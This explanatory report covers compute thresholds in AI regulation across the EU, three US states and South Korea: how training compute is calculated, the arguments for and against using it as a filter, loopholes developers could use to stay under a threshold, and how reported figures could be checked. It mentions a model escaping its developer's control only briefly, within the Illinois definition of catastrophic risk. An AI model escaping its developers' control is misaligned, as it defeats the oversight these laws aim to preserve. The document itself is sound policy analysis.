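# Compute thresholds for AI models and who is qualified to assess their risks

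## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which its developer takes on extra legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and South Korea combines 10^26 with two further conditions.

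Legislators use compute thresholds to regulate the largest models without regulating the many developers who train smaller ones. Thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. People disagree about whether thresholds pick out the right models. Few outside organisations can closely examine models this large, because the models are expensive to run and their developers control access to them.

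### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in operations per second. Writers on AI law sometimes confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this mistake, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* adds "per second" to the Korean threshold, which is also a total.

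A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model works through text that software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token there is a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so the two together come to about six operations per parameter per token. That gives the standard estimate, where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

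C ≈ 6 × P × D

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American states' threshold. The same model can therefore be in the strictest tier for general-purpose models in the EU but not count as a "frontier model" in California.

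Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can need more compute than a large one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two anonymous examples that illustrate this. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

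The Commission offers the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so entering their full parameter count would overstate the total. A developer can instead calculate the total from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

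Under the guidelines, a developer may use either method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size could put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. Llama 3.1 405B is not that close, since 30% either way gives a range of roughly 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

### What the lines meant in dollars in 2024

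In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold at 2024 prices. He assumed H100 chips rented at 2 dollars an hour, doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching 10^25 takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs about 6.9 million dollars. Clark added 50% because training runs rarely go to plan, which brought his estimates to about 10.4 million dollars for 10^25 and 104 million for 10^26.

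These prices date from that time and cover only computing, not salaries or data. They also depend on the numerical precision used in training, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Its own example uses the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, 989 trillion operations per second, which is about half of Clark's figure. On Clark's other assumptions, a developer who trains at 16 bits would pay about twice as much to reach the same legal threshold.

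Clark predicted that the EU would regulate more developers than it had expected when it drafted the law, because many companies had spent more than 10 million dollars on one training run, while probably very few American companies had spent 100 million.

### Where the lines are in force

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold to US policy. It required developers to tell the federal government about general-purpose models above that threshold and show how they had tested them. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold directly to Biden's order. The federal government now has no compute threshold.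 A Trump administration order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and according to the legal-news site Mondaq, it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

California acted first among the states, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In New York, Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's test, annual revenue above 500 million dollars, according to the law firm Morrison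 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the law's annual independent audits as the main difference from the other two laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only these three states as having enacted such laws. Similarly structured bills are at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts.

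South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the law uses a compute threshold of 10^26 together with two other criteria. Article 51 of the EU AI Act contains the EU's 10^25 threshold. The lower EU figure of 10^23 comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers.

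| Rule | Trigger | Legal effect | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model, whose provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
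| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP in total | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report and secure | As above | EU AI Act; European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government, including on testing | Revoked January 2025 | Clark; Mondaq |
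| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cooley; Mondaq |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations, with the same revenue test | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office | In force from 1 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster; CSIS |
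| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above the same revenue | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Morrison Foerster; Mondaq |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and potential for broad impact, all together | Risk management programme, incident response, filings with the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration; Eichen |

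The thresholds are similar numbers with different legal force. In the American states, the number is part of a definition. A broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model, even if its developer shows that it performs poorly. Under EU law, the number creates a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut. In South Korea, a model must meet three conditions, of which the compute threshold is one, and the other two leave the ministry a good deal of judgement. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three. By July 2026, Mondaq was reporting that a handful of models had passed 10^26. If some of those already existed in January, either the ministry estimated their compute differently or they did not meet both of the vaguer conditions.

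Laws also differ in how they count compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the final law, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It includes both integer and floating-point operations. The European rules are much more detailed, and the same model could have somewhat different totals under the two texts.

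### The European procedure, step by step

A provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) first has to determine whether the model is general-purpose, and the 10^23 FLOP threshold helps with that. A consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the example models below 10^23 were academic and non-profit research projects, and so unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The range of tasks a model can do also matters, so a chess program or a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

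Providers should estimate their compute for the 10^25 threshold before the main training run begins. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which the European Commission reads as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes initial training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data that are not publicly accessible. Discarded samples also count, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must include the compute used for all 100.

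Several large items stay out of the total:

- testing that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

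The first exclusion is sensible, since running more safety tests should not push a developer over a regulatory threshold. The last exclusion has odd results. When a large model generates private training text for a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate that text but not the compute used to train the large model.

If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The two weeks start when the provider knows that the model will exceed the threshold, so notice may be due before training has finished or even begun. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because later training by the same company adds to it.

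The Act presumes that a model above the line has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It treats models with such capabilities as carrying systemic risk, but crossing the line does not legally establish that a model is dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as carrying systemic risk, based on other evidence. It expects the benchmark for high-impact capabilities to rise as the leading models improve, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it through secondary legislation. Article 51 gives it that power for cases such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

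A provider may contest the classification by sending arguments with the notification, but it bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its compute. To support this, the Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and it strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training methods. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is barely above 10^25 has a better case as the most advanced models move further above it. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of the provider's continuing duty to reduce them.

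Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The full duties apply from the time the model meets the threshold, and a provider whose arguments are accepted is released from them only from the day it learns of the decision, so it has to comply while the Commission decides. If the facts behind the decision later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the acceptance can lapse. A provider that never notifies the Commission risks designation and a fine.

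A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute and that model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

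### What a developer above the line must do

In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk owe everything that other general-purpose providers owe, and they lose the exemptions for open-source releases. On top of that, the European Commission lists four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
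- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or they can argue that their own method is equivalent. The risk duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission says starts with the large initial training run. For models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

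The American laws rely more on publication. The engrossed Illinois bill requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it deploys one, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

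South Korea sets more detailed rules for how companies operate internally. According to Eichen, developers must update the documented risks every quarter, and the people assessing those risks must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Developers must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

### Evaluation, audit and the demand for assessors

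Nearly all these duties require either an evaluation or an audit. An evaluation tests the model. The evaluator might give it hacking tasks, or try to talk it into giving instructions for a weapon, and record what it can do and how it behaves. An audit checks whether the developer's safety practices, and its claims about them, meet a stated standard. The EU's adversarial testing is a form of evaluation. The yearly check in Illinois is an audit, in which the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. An auditor could find that a company had followed its own framework without testing the model at all, so a company could pass an audit even if its model had an alarming capability that an evaluator could find.

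Nobody can tell from a count of operations how a particular model will respond to a request for help with a cyberattack, so a model that crosses the threshold still needs testing by an assessor, who may be an outsider or a member of the developer's own staff. Clark warned in 2024 that governments would need to hire people able to interpret the test results. Few outside assessors were available when the European duties began. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that the field of external evaluators was "still developing", with methods that might at first be inconsistent, and promised to take this into account in enforcement.

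Demand for risk assessments will grow if the thresholds stay where they are. Mondaq cites analysts' projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws differ on how much of this work outsiders must do. Illinois requires an independent auditor, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors. Each of these governments has had to decide which models should be examined and who should examine them.

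## The case for training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest argument for using training compute to select models. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they argue that it is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, as long as later decisions are based on something better.

### Why compute is convenient to regulate

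When developers use more computation to train a model, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls fairly predictably, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. More people will also rely on it, so its mistakes will matter more.

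Training compute also has practical advantages. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate, whereas benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) can quickly go out of date. Because a developer knows the number before training starts, it can secure its computers before there is a trained model to steal.

Outsiders can check training compute, at least in principle. A company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also harder to understate than benchmark results without weakening the model. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, but a developer could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark without reducing its abilities.

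Training compute also indicates how much a developer spent. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 run at about 7 million dollars and of a 10^26 run at about 70 million, close to Clark's estimates before he added his allowance for mishaps. Few start-ups or university groups spend that much on one run, so thresholds at these levels exempt most of them. That will change if computing keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. If that continued, a 10^26 run would cost a tenth as much after about seven years, and an unchanged threshold would reach much smaller companies.

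They compared compute with other possible triggers on the same points. The table shows some of their ratings, which are first-pass judgements, not measurements.

| Trigger | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training | Ease of outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
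| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute does well because it has no low rating on any criterion and is available early, although other metrics correlate better with risk. Parameter count is nearly as convenient, but developers can change it substantially without changing what the model can do, for instance by deleting redundant parameters after training.

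### From compute to risk in three steps

Compute is linked to risk indirectly, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect.

Scaling laws are based on past observations, so the link between compute and loss is not guaranteed to hold. It could weaken if researchers moved away from deep learning, or if the large initial training run became less important to a model's final capabilities. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Heim and Koessler expect such changes to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

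The relationship between loss and capability is uneven. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although even larger models did better again on some of those tasks. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because of how people test for them. A mathematics test that gives credit only for exactly right answers will show no improvement while a model's answers are getting closer but are still wrong.

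Risk depends on the model, but also on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are willing and able to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell whether this reduction is larger than the risk that greater capability adds.

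Some invented numbers show how quickly such a chain loses information. Suppose that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and that compute affected risk only through loss and capability. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51 squared is 0.26), so it would be a bad way to tell which of two large models is more dangerous.

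A first filter only has to separate a small group of models that might include dangerous ones from a much larger group that almost certainly does not, which is easier than ranking models by risk. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the serious error, so the argument depends on such models being rare. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, to whom Heim and Koessler reply, doubts that compute is a good enough guide to risk for this purpose.

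### Why compute should not choose the safeguards

Heim and Koessler propose that a measure only loosely connected to risk should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, while expensive or permanent duties need a measure closer to the risk itself. Crossing a compute threshold can therefore trigger duties to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. These duties give the government information and make the company spend money on understanding its model. Whether the company must then restrict access to the model or withhold it should depend on the results, such as whether the model exceeds a capability threshold.

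They allow some precautions to be based on compute alone. A company might have to protect a very large model against theft before anyone knows what it can do, but it should be able to relax that protection if tests show the model does not need it.

They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Discrimination by hiring software arises from how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. They point to existing examples of a simple screen before a full assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level, and does a fuller ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess its systemic risks, whether or not anyone has shown that it is harmful.

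Current laws only partly follow this advice. In the EU, crossing the threshold triggers duties to mitigate risk and secure the model as well as to evaluate it. Heim and Koessler hoped that the code of practice would make the mitigations depend on test results. They also read the Act as allowing a provider to drop the extra duties if its model turns out not to pose systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines are stricter, and good safeguards do not release a provider from those duties. The American state laws have no such exemption, but they mostly require publishing and reporting, which Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can justify. The yearly audit in Illinois is harder to fit into their scheme, because developers must pay for it every year even if their test results are good.

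### The legal argument

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. The article, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, is not independent support because Heim is one of its four authors. It describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and calls for every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it.

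Their legal argument is that a number in the text lets a developer know beforehand whether the rules apply. Policymakers often address "advanced" or "dangerous" systems without a test for what counts. The G7's voluntary code of conduct from 2023, for example, is for "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", and a company could argue for years about whether it is one of them. The authors add that a regulator can use the number to control how much a rule costs, because a higher threshold covers fewer developers.

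They also think that compute could matter in court where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a judge has to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A claimant could argue that, given what developers know about scaling laws, a company training an unusually large model should have expected unusual abilities and protected the model accordingly. Compute might also help show that a company broke its own published safety policy, if the policy promised stronger protection for more capable models. This part of the argument is speculative, and the authors note that American courts have seldom allowed tort claims over defective software.

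### What start-ups would pay without a filter

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill whose threshold combined 10^26 training operations with a training cost above $100 million. He questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. The following month, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that measuring risks directly would hurt the companies that critics of thresholds wanted to protect, because without a filter every new model would need tests for dangerous capabilities, and only the largest developers could afford them.

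Transformer, an AI news site, defended thresholds for what it called anticipated risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but the next ones might, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. It expected those abilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It proposed setting the threshold just above the existing generation of models, testing every model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing alarming. The proposal deals with the first appearance of a dangerous ability. Transformer set aside in a footnote the question of what to do later, when smaller models acquire the same ability and a rising threshold no longer covers them.

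Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, of which 20 are above the compute threshold. A full evaluation costs 500,000 dollars per model, and estimating and reporting a model's compute costs 1,000 dollars. Ten of the 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and nine of those ten are above the threshold. Evaluators always recognise a dangerous model when they test it.

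| | Evaluate every model | Screen by compute first |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimates | None | 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million |
| Full evaluations | 1,000 × $500,000 = $500 million | 20 × $500,000 = $10 million |
| Total cost | $500 million | $11 million |
| Dangerous models found | 10 | 9 |
| Cost per dangerous model found | $50 million | About $1.2 million |

Screening saves $489 million but misses one dangerous model. Suppose that model could cause $1 billion in damage, Illinois's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and that an evaluation would have prevented it. Evaluating every model would then be worth the money only if the chance of that incident was at least 49%.

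The result depends heavily on where the dangerous models are. If five of the ten were below the line, the same 489 million dollars would find five more, or one for every 98 million dollars. Full evaluation would then pay for itself if each missed model had about a 10% chance of causing the billion-dollar incident, or a 1% chance of causing one ten times as costly. Screening would still cost 11 million dollars, and a regulator who tested only the 20 models above the line would see no sign of the change. Someone has to test a few models below the line occasionally to find out whether the filter still works.

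A fixed evaluation cost would burden small companies more. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^26-operation training run costs about 70 million dollars, so a hypothetical evaluation costing about 500,000 dollars would add 0.7%. A 10^24-operation run costs about 700,000 dollars, so the same evaluation would add roughly 70%.

Transformer's argument is persuasive against a law requiring full evaluation of every model, but less so against other filters that are easy to apply. Transformer dismisses the number of users, a model's demonstrated impact and the money spent on it, because they track performance less well than compute does and because many of them become known only after release. But a developer knows its spending before release, and Transformer itself relies on the close correlation between compute and cost when it argues that thresholds spare start-ups.

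### Staying under the line

A filter based on training compute also gives developers a number to stay under. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a model more capable without increasing its counted training compute. Some of the paper's American examples concern Biden's order, which was in force when it was written but no longer is, though developers can still use the techniques.

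A company with a model just below the threshold could train it further on general-purpose data and call this fine-tuning. It could then argue that only the original run counts. Biden's order did not settle whether the further training counts too. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. They did not want to count all fine-tuning because it typically uses less than 1% of the original compute and is very common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

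The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so they treated a fall of 2% as the smallest improvement that is reliably real. The necessary increase in compute is then:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. Under this rule, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 10^25 would stay outside the American threshold, even though the total is 1.05 × 10^26, because the fine-tuning is only 10.5% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning with 1.5 × 10^25 (15.8%) would bring it inside. They mistakenly give the example of models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as ones the rule would bring in, but adding 15% gives only about 1.7 × 10^25.

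A 2% fall in loss is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, to show that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. All three used less than 10% extra compute, so the 15% rule would cover none of them. The EU and the engrossed Illinois bill count the developer's own fine-tuning however little compute it uses, which closes this loophole more completely.

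Heim and Koessler instead recommended counting only the large initial training run. They thought fine-tuning used too little compute and happened too often to be worth measuring, and that scaling laws are based on the initial run anyway. They knew that changes made after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so they proposed setting the threshold lower from the start, perhaps by a factor of ten.

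Reusing an older model is harder to deal with. One form is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, the student learns from a teacher but may surpass it, and in reincarnation, the developer uses an earlier system to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the necessary compute by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market, and sell only a student that is officially below the threshold.

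The factor of ten is an upper estimate from mixed evidence. In one kickstarting experiment, the student matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. But some of the distillation examples compare model sizes rather than training compute. In the experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models saved 60%, a factor of only 2.5. They acknowledge that researchers did not design most of these experiments to measure savings.

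Two fixes have been proposed for student models, which learn from another model's outputs and can fall below the threshold even when that model, the teacher, is above it. A legislator could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own total. Or the threshold could be ten times lower for models that reuse others, which would make it 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The European Commission has adopted neither, and leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. Covering every student would close the gap, but it would also reach people whom thresholds are supposed to spare, such as the team of six that made Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

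Developers can also use model expansion, which means adding new parameters to a trained model and training the result. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Published compute savings range from 20% to 76%. For models built this way, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or lowering it to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings, with thresholds ten times lower in the EU. The EU's cumulative count probably covers a developer whose two training stages together exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it does not cover one whose savings keep the total below that threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss developers who shift computation from training to answering, which a training total does not include.

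Heim and Koessler rated compute as hard to evade, but they assumed that the developer's methods stay the same, and these loopholes involve changing the methods. Developers use these techniques all the time to save money, so a regulator cannot tell from total compute whether a developer is evading the threshold or just cutting costs. But a company that wants the most capable model in the world has little reason to stay below the threshold. It can use every one of these techniques and still spend as much on compute as before. The loopholes therefore matter most for models one step behind the leaders, which may still be dangerous if the leaders already are.

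To apply the fixes, a regulator has to know which older models a developer used, how it used them and how much compute they took. That is far more information than one number, much of which a cloud company could not confirm.

### Checking a developer's figure

Even the figure for total training compute comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme, and finds that none of them has an independent technical way to verify reported compute. It then rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use.

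Cloud billing records are ready now. Providers already log which chips a customer rented and for how long, and a regulator could compare that with the reported total. Take an invented case in which a developer reports 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the bills show 50 million hours on H100 chips. At the 16-bit peak speed in the Commission's own example, 989 trillion operations per second, those hours could yield at most:

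(50 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer's figure is correct if the chips reached 50% of their peak speed, but at 57% the model would be above 10^26. Billing records therefore cannot settle a close case. They would settle one far from the threshold, since a developer with only 10 million chip-hours could not have reached 10^26 on those chips at that precision, even at full speed. Billing records also omit computing done in the developer's own data centres, and one provider's records don't show what the customer rented from others.

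Other methods can help with particular gaps:

- Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative conditions, but Ansari found no systematic test against a customer who was trying to disguise the work.
- Electricity meters reveal large computing jobs, although power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody has published the rate of false alarms.
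- H100 chips already contain counters that record operations. Engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them, so a determined developer might tamper with them.

Tamper-resistant counters inside the chip would provide much better evidence, but no working prototype exists, so regulators cannot rely on them for the thresholds now in force. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the counters.

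Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine the problem in international treaties, where the parties may well cheat. An inspector could audit a developer's declared training run by rerunning parts of it and checking whether the results match, or by asking for a cryptographic proof that the training happened as described. Of the eight treaty proposals they compared, three include reruns and four include proofs.

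Neither method detects an undeclared training run. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 50% of the peak speed above, a data centre of that size would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about 23 days and the American threshold in nearly eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

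Domestic regulators are in a better position than treaty inspectors because they can demand invoices, question staff and fine a company that lied. Transformer argued that a company was very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceive the government about it, given how many ways there are to get caught. That is plausible when a leading company would have to hide an entire training run. A company near the threshold can take less risk by choosing assumptions that lower its estimate, since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

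Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, 1,000 H100s could reach it in about 23 days. Far more companies can rent 1,000 chips than 10,000, and a regulator would have to check their compute figures and also find out whose models they had distilled.

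## The case against scale as a measure of danger

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is a poor guide to the harm a model can do, and that a threshold gives the largest developers influence over what governments treat as a risk and what evidence they see. Both objections would apply even if every developer reported its compute honestly.

### Why 10^25 or 10^26?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the fullest case against using scale to measure danger. She accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, which can include private information. But both problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. In the policies she examined, she found no explanation for setting the line at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than elsewhere, and she found no clear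 scientific support for either figure.

To set a compute threshold on scientific grounds, a legislator would have to know roughly how much compute produces a particular dangerous ability. Scaling laws do not supply this, because they predict a model's loss rather than its specific abilities. Researchers also often fit them to fewer than 100 data points, since each point requires training a whole model. Skill at writing code has improved along a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Hooker concludes that nobody can yet forecast dangerous abilities well enough to base a threshold on the forecasts.

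Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Some models can read whole books along with a question, so a user can supply specialised biological data that the developer never used in training. Developers also connect models to search engines and other tools, or combine several models in one product, and the resulting system may do far more than any of its parts alone. Hooker adds that a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The European Commission deliberately accepts this result and does not exempt providers for having safeguards.

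Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. She points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. These examples compare size, but the laws' thresholds are set in compute, so they are evidence against a compute threshold only if the better model also used less compute. Hooker also had a stake in the issue. She headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which made Aya 23 and published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer drawing on her essay.

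Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to find ways of using less compute, which makes compute a worse guide to danger. The effect is probably small, because a company facing a computing bill of $70 million already has a strong reason to economise.

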